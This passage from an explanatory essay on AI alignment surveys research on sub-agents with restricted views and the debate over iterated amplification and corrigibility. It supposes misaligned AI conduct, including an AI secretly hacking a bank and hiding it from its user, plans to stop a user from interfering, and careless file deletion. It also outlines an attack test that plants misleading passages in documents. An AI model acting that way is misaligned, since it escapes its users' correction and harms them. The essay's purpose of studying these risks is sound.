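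In the usual version, one call to the addition program loops through all the columns of digits, so the network's memory builds up as it goes. In the recursive version, the program adds one column, moves one place to the left and calls itself. The new call starts with a blank memory, so it has no record of whether it is on the third column or the three-thousandth.

The training set for quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, had only four examples, each a list of five numbers. The researchers tested both versions on 30 random lists at each of several lengths. The recursive version sorted every list, while the usual version sorted all of those with seven numbers, 73% of those with 11, 30% of those with 20 and none of those with 70.

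Partial isolation was not enough for a model to sort lists much longer than those it trained on. Bubble sort, a simpler sorting method, needs three recursive calls to keep every step independent of the list's length. After training on two-number lists, a version with only one of these calls sorted 23% of three-number lists and no eight-number lists. The fully recursive version sorted every list, up to 90 numbers long.

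The recursive design also made it possible to prove that the network is correct on valid inputs of any length. Each call runs for a fixed number of steps and sees a limited set of values, so the network can encounter only finitely many situations within a call. Cai and colleagues listed these situations for each algorithm and built test problems that covered them all. Addition took 20,181 problems, sorting the points of a graph into a valid order took 73 graphs, and quicksort took a single list of ten numbers. The network matched the correct program on every problem, which completed the proof. The usual version of the addition program also added 5,000-digit numbers correctly, but nobody could prove that it always would.

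The size of the proof depended heavily on what the network could see. In the first bubble sort, the network read the two numbers it was comparing, which made the list of cases far too long. When the researchers changed the input to show only which number was larger, one list of ten numbers covered every case. An earlier version of their quicksort had generalised to long inputs just as well as the final one but was too complicated to verify.

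The researchers supplied the decomposition themselves by training the network on complete step-by-step records. They acknowledged that their procedure wouldn't work for inputs such as handwritten digits or recorded speech, where the number of cases could be infinite. A checker that reads a landlord's own words has the same problem.

### The same task with and without the surrounding text

Yang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained two identical small models on the same worked arithmetic problems, but one model read the entire record of the calculation so far, while the other read only the sub-problem it was working on. The correct next step was the same for both, so any difference in the results had to come from what each model was given to read.

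The training calculations were up to 595 tokens long. The answers are single digits, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Length compared with the training limit | Correct when reading the sub-problem only | Correct when reading the full record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
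| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The researchers suspected that the full record contained shortcuts, so they planted some. In each of six experiments, a clue in the record agreed with the answer in training but not in the test. For example, the final answer might depend on whether it fell at an odd or even position in the record. The model that read the full record was nearly perfect in training conditions but got between 0.3% and 14.7% right in the tests. In 70% to 99% of cases, it gave the answer that matched the clue. The other model, which couldn't see the clues, got 86% to 99.7% right.

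Their explanation starts from a standard result in learning theory. Suppose a rule takes k bits to describe and fits all n training examples. If the learner always picks the shortest rule that fits, then with probability 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same distribution is at most

(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

A 1,000-bit rule that fits 100,000 examples therefore has an error rate of at most 0.7%, with 95% confidence. A model that reads everything can learn the right rule, but it must also learn to ignore irrelevant text. Yang and colleagues prove that ignoring it lengthens the rule by at most a constant factor. If the factor were 2, the bound would rise to 1.4%. So a restricted view helps only a little when training and test problems come from the same distribution.

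The preference for short rules can hurt performance when the problems change. A rule such as "copy the number that appears here" may be much shorter than the real method and fit the training data just as well. The paper proves that if a model reading the full record finds a rule shorter than any that fits using the sub-problem alone, it gets at least one training sub-problem right in context but wrong when the surrounding text is removed.

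A model that reads only the sub-problem can't fail in this way. If it answers a sub-problem correctly in training, it will answer the same sub-problem correctly inside any larger task. But it may still fail on new sub-problems, which is how the researchers explain the fall to 76.4%. Some sub-problems in the longest calculations were longer than any in training.

Christiano argued for restricting what sub-agents see because small queries are more likely to have come up before. The arithmetic experiments give a second reason. They show that extra text can do harm even when the relevant part of a query is completely familiar, because the model may have learned to depend on the rest of the query.

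### Documents 20 times longer than the training examples

Sandlund tried a similar idea on ordinary text, using the system described earlier that limits each sub-agent to 8,000 tokens. Without training, most models used it badly. The untrained Qwen model, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 delegated only occasionally. Sometimes they tried to read the whole document despite the limit, and sometimes they passed the original question unchanged to a new sub-agent. Claude Opus 4.6 did divide documents into ranges, but it created so many sub-agents that a test of 100 questions cost more than $300, and it still overcounted.

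So Sandlund fine-tuned the Qwen model on synthetic demonstrations of how to divide a task. Besides the halving described earlier, the demonstrations covered tasks where order matters, in which each sub-agent reads a slice, updates a running result and passes it to the next. The training documents were 4,000 to 14,000 tokens long. In half of the training data, each sub-agent had a budget of only 3,000 tokens, which forced it to split even short documents.

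The tests used documents of up to 320,000 tokens. RULER is a set of 13 fairly simple tasks, such as finding a sentence hidden in a long text. OOLONG-synth asks questions that depend on nearly every item in the document, such as which label is most common. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since improved on, read each document in full.

| Document length in tokens | RULER: Sandlund | RULER: GPT-5.4 | OOLONG-synth: Sandlund | OOLONG-synth: GPT-5.4 |
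|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.949 | 0.954 | 0.606 | 0.718 |
| 20,000 | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.540 | 0.666 |
| 40,000 | 0.929 | 0.954 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| 80,000 | 0.885 | 0.954 | 0.561 | 0.539 |
| 160,000 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 0.464 | 0.556 |
| 320,000 | 0.858 | 0.954 | 0.470 | 0.479 |

On average, the small model remained impressively accurate on documents more than 20 times longer than any in its training, but results differed greatly between tasks. The system found every hidden sentence at every length. On questions that follow a variable through a series of assignments, it scored 1.00 up to 40,000 tokens but 0.64 at 320,000. On finding the most common words, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.18. Sandlund attributes this drop to sub-agents discarding part of their word counts before reporting to the agent above, which matters more as the common words make up a smaller share of the text.

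The samples were small. At each length, RULER had five questions per task and OOLONG-synth had 30 in total. The difference of 0.009 between the two systems on the longest OOLONG-synth documents equals about a quarter of a question. If each answer were scored as either right or wrong, the standard error of a score on 30 questions would be about 0.09, so the fall from 0.606 to 0.470 could be partly or entirely due to chance.

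The cause of the decline is also unclear. Sandlund says that mistakes in labelling and merging compound on longer documents, and that there is also a mismatch with the training distribution from 160,000 tokens. The scores don't distinguish between these causes. If every handover in variable tracking had the same chance of success at any document length, halving the document would halve the number of handovers, so the new score would be the square root of the old one. Given the score of 0.64 at 320,000 tokens, we would expect 0.80 at 160,000 and 0.89 at 80,000. The actual scores were 0.84 and 0.92. This is weak evidence because there were only five questions at each length, but compounding could produce the decline even if no individual query had become harder.

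At least one source of distribution shift is obvious. Every sub-agent sees the document's total length and position numbers, so a sub-agent reading an ordinary 5,000-token passage of a long test document may see numbers more than 20 times larger than in training. Developers could easily remove this difference by hiding the total length and numbering each passage from zero. It would be interesting to see whether this improved the scores.

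### Other systems with small views

*MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler arrangement. Its model reads a document 5,000 tokens at a time and keeps notes of up to 1,024 tokens, which it replaces after each piece. At the end it answers from the notes alone. The researchers trained it on documents of up to 60,000 tokens, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

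On 128 questions at each length, the larger of the two models got 80.5% right with 7,000 tokens of text and 71.1% with 3.5 million. The longest training documents needed about 12 rounds of note-taking, while the longest tests needed 700. A Qwen model of the same size, built to read a million tokens at once, fell from 60.2% to zero at 896,000 tokens. Without the reinforcement learning, the small-context arrangement lost a lot of accuracy as documents got longer, so the small view alone doesn't explain the result.

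One of the failures shows how the notes can become unfamiliar even though each piece of text is the same size. The question was where a singer's former employer had its headquarters. By the 60th piece, the notes were full of irrelevant facts. The model found the location of the headquarters in piece 289 and added it to the end of the notes, but there was no room, so the system cut it off. The model later tidied its notes and found the employer's name in piece 433, but it had already lost the location and gave a wrong answer. This problem is unlikely to arise in 12 rounds.

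Zhang and colleagues tested whether extra levels of delegation help when the main model handles the text through code. Their hardest task requires comparing nearly every pair of entries in a document. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the document directly. It scored 43.9 when it could access the text through code, and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 when it also had one, two and three levels of delegation. But extra levels didn't help Qwen3-Coder, which scored 23.1 with one level and 21.1 with three. It often made syntax errors in its code, and its sub-agents made them too.

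They also trained a small model to find two items in each text of 64,000 tokens, and it got better at finding eight items in texts of a million tokens. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to delegate to copies of itself and how to communicate with them. They report that the resulting agents generalise to tasks much harder than the ones they trained on. Sandlund tried adding a similar training stage, with less success. The results varied widely, and the model settled on simpler strategies that made it worse overall.

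The most extreme division of labour is in MAKER, a system from the 2025 paper *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. MAKER completed the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each agent proposes a single move. It sees the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. Several agents propose each move, and the system accepts the first answer to get a set number of votes ahead.

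Voting is very effective here because the mistakes are mostly random. If agents independently make a particular wrong move 0.2% of the time and are otherwise right, that move has about an 8 in a billion chance of getting three votes ahead. The chance of a mistake anywhere in the puzzle would then be less than 1%. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to work out how to divide up the task.

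### Leaf queries, merging queries and planning queries

A leaf query asks a sub-agent to read a piece of the original text. A merging query asks it to combine other sub-agents' replies, and a planning query asks it to decide how to divide the work. Increasing the size of the task affects these three kinds of query very differently.

Suppose a document contains a customer review every 50 tokens and the question is how many are positive. Each leaf reads 5,000 tokens, or 100 reviews, regardless of the document's length. A 320,000-token document has more leaves, but their queries needn't look any different. The merging queries do change, because the lowest ones add two numbers of at most 100, while the root adds two numbers that could each be as high as 3,200.

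This tree has 64 leaves and 63 merging sub-agents. If no training document was longer than 14,000 tokens, the 31 merging sub-agents that cover 20,000 tokens or more are working outside the training range. They receive about a quarter of the queries, but every leaf's count passes through five of them to reach the answer.

How much the merging queries change depends on what the replies contain. When sub-agents look for a hidden sentence, the merging queries can stay the same however large the tree is, as they did for the lease splitters. Sandlund's perfect scores on that task fit with this. Counting words is much harder because a longer document can contain more distinct words, so the replies grow until the sub-agents have to leave something out.

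Developers can sometimes split the merging into smaller steps too. Cai and colleagues' recursive program adds 5,000-digit numbers one column at a time, so no step has to process a large number. A sub-agent could use the same method to add two large counts. But nobody has an equally simple procedure for weighing a transit system's cost against its risks, which is the kind of merging iterated amplification would need.

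Keeping planning tasks similar to those seen in training seems even harder. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, concentrating on the root call, which directs the others. They reasoned that answering a delegated question is much like what a general-purpose model already does, whereas writing code to examine and divide up a text is a new skill. After training on only 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks, the model's scores rose by a median of 28% across four tests.

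The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made up of linked sub-problems. On the mathematics problems, the model scored 26.0% alone but only 5.6% when it could delegate. With added hints about how to divide the problems, it scored 32.0%. The results for computer science followed the same pattern, at 40.4%, 11.0% and 46.0%. In logic and chess, delegation helped even without the hints. The sub-agents had the same abilities with and without the hints, so the hints mostly changed the plan. Good performance at the leaves is therefore weak evidence of good performance at the root. The results don't prove that the planning queries were unlike those in training, since the model might simply be bad at planning such problems.

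The bound on failures can take account of these differences. So far it has used a single density ratio, C, for every query, which has to be large enough for the least familiar type. If a task makes nᵣ calls of type r, and that type has its own density ratio Cᵣ and test failure rate pᵣ, the chance of a failure per task is at most

Σ nᵣCᵣpᵣ

Suppose that 96 of the 127 calls have a ratio of 1.1, the other 31 have a ratio of 100, and the failure rate is one in a million for both groups. Applying the ratio of 100 to every call gives an upper bound of about 1.3% on the chance that at least one call fails. Treating the two groups separately lowers the bound to about 0.3%, nearly all of it from the 31 unfamiliar calls, so extra tests would be most useful there. But if tests of short documents never produce such queries, the bound gives no guarantee, and the developers would have to run some large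 tasks to collect them.

### What a direct test would measure

All of these studies measure accuracy on harmless tasks. They seldom measure how similar deployment queries are to training queries, and none of them tests resistance to attacks. Cai and colleagues come closest to measuring similarity, since they listed every possible input, but they did so only for simple algorithms. Yang and colleagues changed the text around a sub-problem in a way that would mislead a model that relies on shortcuts, but they did not search for text that would make the model misbehave.

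A direct test would need at least two systems built from the same model, one whose sub-agents have a restricted view and one whose sub-agents can read everything. Both would train on the same short documents with the same amount of computation. The researchers would then freeze the models, run them on much longer documents, and record every query each sub-agent received.

Experimenters could measure similarity by training a classifier to distinguish queries from short documents from those from long ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a classifier gets 62% of new queries right, the distance is at least 0.24. An accuracy near 50% would be encouraging, though a better classifier might still find a difference. The classifier can also estimate the long-to-short density ratio for a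 particular query. If it gives a probability s that the query came from a long document, the ratio is roughly s/(1 − s).

The researchers should do this separately for leaf, merging and planning queries. Otherwise, the many leaf queries could hide a big change at the root.

Next, the researchers would need to find out whether unfamiliar queries cause failures. With synthetic documents, a program can calculate the right reply to every sub-question. They could give a merging sub-agent these correct replies and see whether it still makes more mistakes on long documents than on short ones. If it doesn't, the decline in the final score comes from accumulated errors. If it does, the queries have become harder, and the researchers can check whether the failure rate stays within the bound.

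In a separate attack test, an attacker would add a passage to each document that shouldn't change the right answer, then search for wording that makes the system give a wrong one. For the lease, this might be a paragraph about parking that leads the system to say dogs are allowed. The researchers would repeat the test with views of 10, 100, 1,000 and 8,000 tokens, giving the attacker the same number of attempts each time. The attacker should be able to spread the text across several pieces and target the messages between sub-agents as well as the leaves.

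For each successful attack, the researchers would rerun the affected query to rule out a chance mistake and count how many other sub-agents the attack corrupted. They would also need to compare systems that are about equally accurate on clean documents, because a system that ignores most of what it reads would be very hard to attack but not very useful.

If the attacker failed on all of 3,000 randomly chosen documents, the researchers could be 95% confident that this attacker, with the same number of attempts, would succeed on fewer than one in 1,000. A more determined attacker might do better, so how the success rate changes with the size of the view would be more informative than any single rate. If Christiano's argument is right, attacks should become much harder to find as the view shrinks from thousands of tokens to a few words. If the success rate was about the same at 10 tokens as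 at 8,000, small views would not provide the security he hoped for.

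## What sub-agents lose when they see less

A sub-agent that reads almost nothing is hard to attack, but it may be bad at its job. Some human skills work only on whole tasks, and sometimes the right answer depends on a fact the sub-agent never sees.

### Skills that people can't put into words

A person who grew up speaking French and English can translate most sentences in seconds but can't state the rules they used. They learned from a huge number of examples, and they can only use that learning when they have something to translate. Wei Dai suggested this example to Christiano, who agreed that some human abilities can't be broken into smaller tasks. If no sub-agent reads the whole sentence, the system loses the skill, even if every sub-agent is bilingual.

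Christiano proposes to split such tasks anyway and accept the loss. At first the translations would get worse. After enough splitting, the system might know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary. In effect, he says, this replaces the original human overseer with an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

Christiano also sketched what would replace the lost skill. Wei Dai had picked a 20-word sentence about restless schoolchildren because it was subtly ambiguous. In the sketch, a sub-agent receives a pointer to the list of words. It goes through every way of cutting the list in two, asks what each half might mean and how plausible each meaning is, and then asks which pairs of meanings fit together. Other sub-agents do the same with the halves. Some might search a large database to see how people normally use a construction.

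Christiano warned that the full tree would be exponentially large. If the sub-agents cut every phrase in every possible way, down to single words, and never reused an answer, they would ask 3¹⁹ (about 1.2 billion) questions about what phrases mean. The sentence contains only 210 different phrases, so storing the answers would greatly reduce the number of questions, but that count leaves out questions about how meanings combine. Even then, Christiano wasn't sure that the system would find the other reading Wei Dai had in mind. It might have to come across the idiom in the database.

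People can still use what they know when they answer small questions. In one of Christiano's examples, the question is which facts relate humans, age and the ocean, and a possible answer is that young humans don't know how to swim in the ocean. A person can give that answer without knowing how it will be used.

Wei Dai also worried that this method replaces translation with linguistics. A model might learn to translate from examples long before it could learn to apply a theory of grammar, so a system that had to translate by applying the theory would fall behind one that didn't. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on iterated amplification. Today's language models can both translate and explain grammar, so the example is less worrying than it was in 2018, but the same problem could arise with any skill that is easier to use than to explain.

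Correcting mistakes is also harder. When a neural network translates a sentence badly, training adjusts all the parts that contributed to the error. In a tree of sub-agents, somebody has to work out which of them went wrong. A programmer debugging translation software can use their feel for the language to judge whether an intermediate result makes sense, but Wei Dai pointed out that sub-agents who see only fragments can't do this. Another participant suggested starting from the corrected translation and working backward, asking at each step how the inputs would have to change. Wei Dai replied that several changes might explain the same error.

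### Understanding what the user wants

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai argues that splitting a task also damages the system's ability to understand requests and to keep the user in control. (Corrigibility here means roughly being helpful while leaving the user able to correct or stop the system.)

A sub-agent has to interpret a request before it can split it. Natural language is full of ambiguities that people with a shallow grasp of it don't notice, so an overseer who works on small pieces would take requests too literally without realising it. Keeping a user in control is at least as hard. When Wei Dai tried to describe how he would do it, he listed building a picture of the user, using it to interpret the request, and balancing the request against the user's values and ability to change course. Like translation, much of this relies on knowledge and judgement that people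 can't examine in themselves.

In the lease example, the root could safely leave out the dog's breed and name. But suppose another tenant is blind and mentions that the dog guides her. Many countries have special rules for guide dogs, so if the root leaves this out too, the interpreter gets a familiar query and could give a wrong answer. Knowing which details matter takes the kind of broad understanding that the restriction removes.

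Christiano proposes that the system make up for lost skills by learning from outside sources. A system that has lost its knowledge of French can still learn to use a dictionary or a human translator safely. He concedes that using outside information carries its own risks, but hopes at least to separate them from the problem of training the system.

Wei Dai saw two difficulties. First, if the system has to learn about language and users from outside sources, the sub-agents do little except carry out literal instructions, and the developers might as well train an ordinary model on the same sources. Second, the outside experts have the same weakness as the overseer. Showing them large pieces of a problem may expose them to an attack and corrupt the answers the system learns from, but showing them only small pieces keeps the system from learning everything they know.

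Christiano's main reply was that many of these failures would be honest mistakes. Wei Dai had imagined a user asking an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacking into a bank without knowing that the user would object. Christiano called this a failure of competence that a competent system could probably avoid. In his view, the AI would be incorrigible if it kept the hack secret because it expected the user to correct it. He wanted to reliably avoid incorrigible behaviour, and then make the system competent enough that users could fix its other mistakes.

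Saunders drew the line differently and counted the hack as the kind of failure the method is supposed to prevent. He thought that the AI in this case had formed a rough model of the user's morals and then optimised for it too hard. Knowing that this is dangerous doesn't require a detailed understanding of the user. By contrast, an AI that hacked a bank with the user's approval, but underestimated the police and landed the user in jail, would merely be incompetent.

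Part of this dispute was over the word "corrigibility", which Wei Dai later added a note to his post to say he had used differently from Christiano. But they also disagreed about how the system would develop. Christiano agreed that a small set of simple reasoning steps couldn't reliably detect ambiguities. He hoped to find a set that would get better at this as more sub-agents worked together, without starting to work against the user in the meantime. Wei Dai worried that, until it improved, a system that modeled its users worse than a typical person does would have to refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano wasn't convinced that such a system would be more dangerous overall, since understanding the user is only one of the things that make an assistant safe.

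### A small core of reasoning

Whether the impoverished overseer is good enough depends on what many copies of it can do together. Christiano asks whether a large enough group could become arbitrarily smart or would get stuck. If it could, the simple queries each copy can answer form a "core" for reasoning. The system could then produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour by consulting a lookup table of a person's answers to those queries enough times.

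If people can reason about anything given enough time, then some such core must exist, because the set of all questions a person could express in a lifetime would qualify. Christiano thinks that finding one small enough to check would take a better understanding of intelligence than anyone has. He put the chance at about 50% that amplification, if it works well, would use an explicit core that people understand, and 50% that it would use a messy one learned from human behaviour. An explicit core would make the system much easier to analyse and probably to verify.

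Saunders concluded that it is misleading to say an AI with a low-bandwidth overseer learns to reason from humans. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that. This removes one of the more intuitive reasons for optimism about iterated amplification, that a system made of human-like parts would bring human common sense to its problems.

In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders described a trade-off. If sub-agents see plenty of information, the system could be generally competent, and could even predict which actions would leave the user in control, but it might deliberately work against the user. If sub-agents can receive only a highly restricted set of queries, the system might never do that, but it also might not be competent enough to be useful. He didn't know whether some level of restriction in between would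 make the system both safe and competent enough.

Evan Hubinger was more pessimistic. He told Wei Dai that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive, meaning that developers who didn't restrict their systems this way would probably build more capable ones. He would have liked it to work, but expected that people would have to deal with strange inputs another way, such as by filtering them. Wei Dai recalled that Christiano had been evenly split between the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth versions when he last discussed them.

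Letting sub-agents see more makes verification harder, though. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Hubinger points out that developers who want to be sure how a model behaves have to test every input, whereas they can in principle confirm a property of its internal workings by inspecting the model. A sub-agent with a wide view has far too many possible inputs to test, so developers would need to look inside the model and know what to look for. Hubinger wrote that researchers didn't yet have a good enough account of what a corrigible model looks like on the inside.

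### People solving problems in relay

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment from the autumn of 2018 that tested part of this on people. Players took turns working on programming problems for ten minutes each, starting with only the code and notes that earlier players had left. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One player in the relay described opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes sometimes took a player's whole ten minutes. The relay worked best when someone had already identified a self-contained piece of work. For example, one problem about prime numbers needed a fast test for whether a number was prime, and a player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

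The organisers didn't draw strong conclusions, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have been to blame. The relay limited players' time but not how much they could read in that time, so it was closer to Saunders's high-bandwidth overseer. The group was also far smaller than the enormous trees Christiano has in mind. Still, the relay shows that a player with little context depends heavily on how well someone else has divided the work.

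### Judging arguments one step at a time

With little context, checking an argument should be easier than solving a problem from scratch. Ought (2020) tried such checking in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, using Roger Ebert's film reviews.

For each of 51 reviews, an expert read the whole text and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built the best case for the claim, even if it was false. In the fullest version, several subclaims supported the main claim, each backed by short quotes from the review. A second expert added quotes that undermined the argument.

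The judges hadn't read the review. Each saw one step, either a subclaim with its quotes or the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true on that evidence. At least four people judged each step, and the system accepted the main claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 2,722 judgements.

| | Claim alone | Claim and quotes | Claim, subclaims and quotes |
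|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the judges learned something from the evidence. They were good at rejecting false claims, which Ought cared about most, but they rejected more than half of the true ones. The results don't show that adding subclaims helped. Each accuracy figure comes from about 50 reviews, so its standard error is about 7 percentage points.

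The figures in the table are also inflated, because the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data, separately for each column. For the fullest arguments, the best rule took almost the lowest estimate that any judge gave for a step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23%. When they used the median estimate and a pass mark of 75% instead, accuracy fell to 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so a small change in the rule could change the verdict.

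Under a third rule, the system accepted nine false claims. In eight of those cases, the judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims showed that the reviewer was excited about the film spreading and that the film made political statements, but the reviewer actually admired its artistic treatment of history. The second expert could answer only with quotes, which cannot show that evidence is missing.

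Sometimes the quotes misled people. One false claim said that a film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats". Details scattered through the rest of the review made it clear that they were immature adults, one of whom had graduated from college. In general, according to Ought, a false claim might look more than 60% likely to someone who saw only the quote, but less than 10% likely to someone who had read the full review. In some cases a rebuttal of 300 characters would have been enough, but the limit was 200. In others the relevant context ran through the whole review, which could be 5,000 characters long.

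True claims also became harder to support when sub-agents saw less. One review described a film in which a decent woman gets stuck in traffic, puts up with an old racist at work and then has a stranger give away a plot twist in her new book. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence in it says that the film is good.

Ought hoped that larger trees would fix some of these problems. Its staff wrote the claims and arguments and had instructions to choose claims that suited small trees, so Ought warns against applying the results to claims in general. The only judges who read the full review were the experts who supplied the right answers, so we can't tell exactly how much the restriction reduced accuracy.

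These judges still saw far more than a low-bandwidth overseer would. Those who evaluated quotes could read up to 400 characters, including rebuttals. That is around 70 words, or about 180 bits by Saunders's conversion, and Christiano already felt fairly unsafe at 100 bits. So some questions may require a sub-agent to see more text than anyone could check in advance.

### When the right answer depends on something hidden

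The word "kids" suggested one answer on its own and another in context. If the context hidden from a sub-agent changes between training and use, the right answer to a query can change even though its visible text does not. This is called concept shift, and it can cause a sub-agent to start failing on queries that look exactly like those it saw in training.

Suppose a company uses an amplified overseer to tidy its servers. One sub-agent always gets the same question, "May this file be deleted?", with a pointer to an old log file. Deleting the file is safe if it has a backup, but the query doesn't mention backups. In training, 99% of the files have one, so the sub-agent learns to answer "yes". After release, the company connects some servers that it backs up only half of the time.

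| Situation | Right answer | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file has a backup | Yes | 99% | 50% |
| The file has no backup | No | 1% | 50% |

The sub-agent's error rate rises from 1% to 50%. It receives the same query in every case, so the training and deployment distributions match and the density ratio, C, is 1. A classifier trained to tell deployment queries from training queries would do no better than chance.

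At first sight, the bound on failures guarantees an error rate of at most 1% here. It doesn't apply, because it requires each query to keep the same right answer. To see what went wrong, treat the query Q and the hidden fact h as a pair. The density ratio for the pair is

η(Q, h)/D(Q, h) = η(Q)/D(Q) × η(h | Q)/D(h | Q)

where η(h | Q) is the probability of the hidden fact in deployment among cases with that query, and D(h | Q) is the same for testing. For a file with no backup, the visible part of the ratio is 1 and the hidden part is 0.5/0.01, or 50. Multiplying the 1% error rate by 50 gives 50%, which is the rate the company actually gets.

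The restriction therefore merged two situations into one query, and the shift remained in the part that nobody was measuring. Leaving out a detail does make queries more typical, as it did with the greyhound, but the guarantee holds only if the detail doesn't affect the answer.

Retraining on the same query wouldn't help much. When half the files have no backup, a sub-agent that sees only this question will be wrong half the time whether it says "yes", says "no" or guesses. Checking a random sample of answers would reveal the problem, but only if the checkers can see more than the sub-agent does, in this case the backup records. A checker who sees only the sub-agent's query has no reason to object to "yes".

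The sub-agent could ask another sub-agent whether the file has a backup, but in training, asking would have changed the answer in only one case out of 100, and every question uses some of the budget. A model trained to save operations might well learn not to ask.

The same thing can happen to the lease even if its text stays the same. If a new law stops landlords from refusing pets without a good reason, the interpreter will still see the same question and the same clause 23, but its old answer will be incomplete.

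### Harm that no single step reveals

Even when each sub-agent answers its own question correctly, the group can do something its user would oppose. People can also split a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

Christiano describes a group that asks for the user's values, V, and then asks which behaviour is best according to V. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai and Saunders asked him what was wrong with this. Saunders wondered whether it would be safe if the group had a very good model of the user and didn't optimise too hard. Christiano thought it would never be robustly safe, because "it's just not a good question to be asking."

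He suggested replacing the second question with one that takes V as the group's best guess about the user's values and asks what it should do given that guess. Someone asked only for the best behaviour according to V has no reason to find out whether V is right, while someone who remembers that V is a guess about another person has a reason to check with them. This difference is easy to miss, and Wei Dai estimated that more than 80% of readers had misunderstood the original example.

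Suppose the group is 90% sure that a user wants to delete some old photographs. Deleting them gains 1 point if the user does want this and loses 100 points if not. If the group treats its best guess as certain, deleting scores 1 and asking first only wastes time. If it accounts for the chance that it is wrong, deleting has an expected score of 0.9 − 10, or −9.1. Asking first loses, say, 0.1 points for the user's time, so its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

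Christiano says the group has to do more than allow for uncertainty. It also has to remember that these are supposed to be the user's own values, and it has to avoid harmful steps while planning. If it reasons that it should make sure the user can't interfere, it should recognise that as a bad step. Even when the user only wants toast, a sub-agent should ask for the fastest way to make it that leaves the user in control, not just the fastest way. Alternatively, it could ask for the pros and cons of each method along with the method itself.

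Rewording helps only if the sub-agents do it every time. Christiano thought a group working this way would probably need a larger tree to perform equally well, and he wasn't sure it could do all its planning this way. He also said he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. A person can read each question and find nothing wrong, so the developers need some theory of which kinds of question are dangerous before they write the instructions.

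Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a broader objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He says Christiano once described to him a system of people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of others, without any of them knowing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese produces fluent replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols.

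Searle used the Chinese room to argue that such a system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the system could understand Chinese even though the person inside doesn't. He uses the case to argue that a sub-agent's good intentions can affect only what the sub-agent understands. If the room orders food from a restaurant, the person's own tastes have no influence on the order. He also imagines a group whose members can each learn some algebra in a day, but which somehow designs AI systems using an advanced method from calculus. None of the members could tell whether the group was using the method for good or ill, even if they had permission to depart from their instructions.

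In replies in the same document, Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole, but said his argument never relied on such a guarantee. He thought systems turn against their users only through particular kinds of optimisation. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this kind of optimisation, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and wanted to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

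That answer makes safety depend on how tasks are split. Restricting what sub-agents see makes it harder for them to check whether the split is safe, because a sub-agent asked "which behaviour is best according to [V]?" can't see who asked or what the group will do with the answer.

### Passing on more context

The obvious remedy is to tell sub-agents more. If the query also includes whether the file has a backup, the sub-agent can learn the right answer in each case. Queries that include "no backup" will be 50 times as common in use as in testing, so C rises from 1 to 50, but the developers can now test whether the sub-agent handles them correctly. Out of 10,000 random tests, about 100 will involve files with no backup. If the sub-agent passes every test, the developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3% of such files. Since half of the files in use have no backup,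 these failures would add at most 1.5 percentage points to the overall error rate.

This works because only one fact was missing and somebody knew what it was. Usually nobody knows what is missing, so people are tempted to include everything that might matter. Each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible queries. Ten of them turn 10⁸ queries into about 10¹¹, and 73 are enough to reach the 10³⁰ that worried Christiano. A free-form note increases the number faster, because ten words of typical English carry about 26 bits, as much as 26 yes-or-no facts. A note also gives an attacker a place to insert an argument, and Yang and colleagues found that a model may learn to rely on irrelevant text that happens to be there in training.

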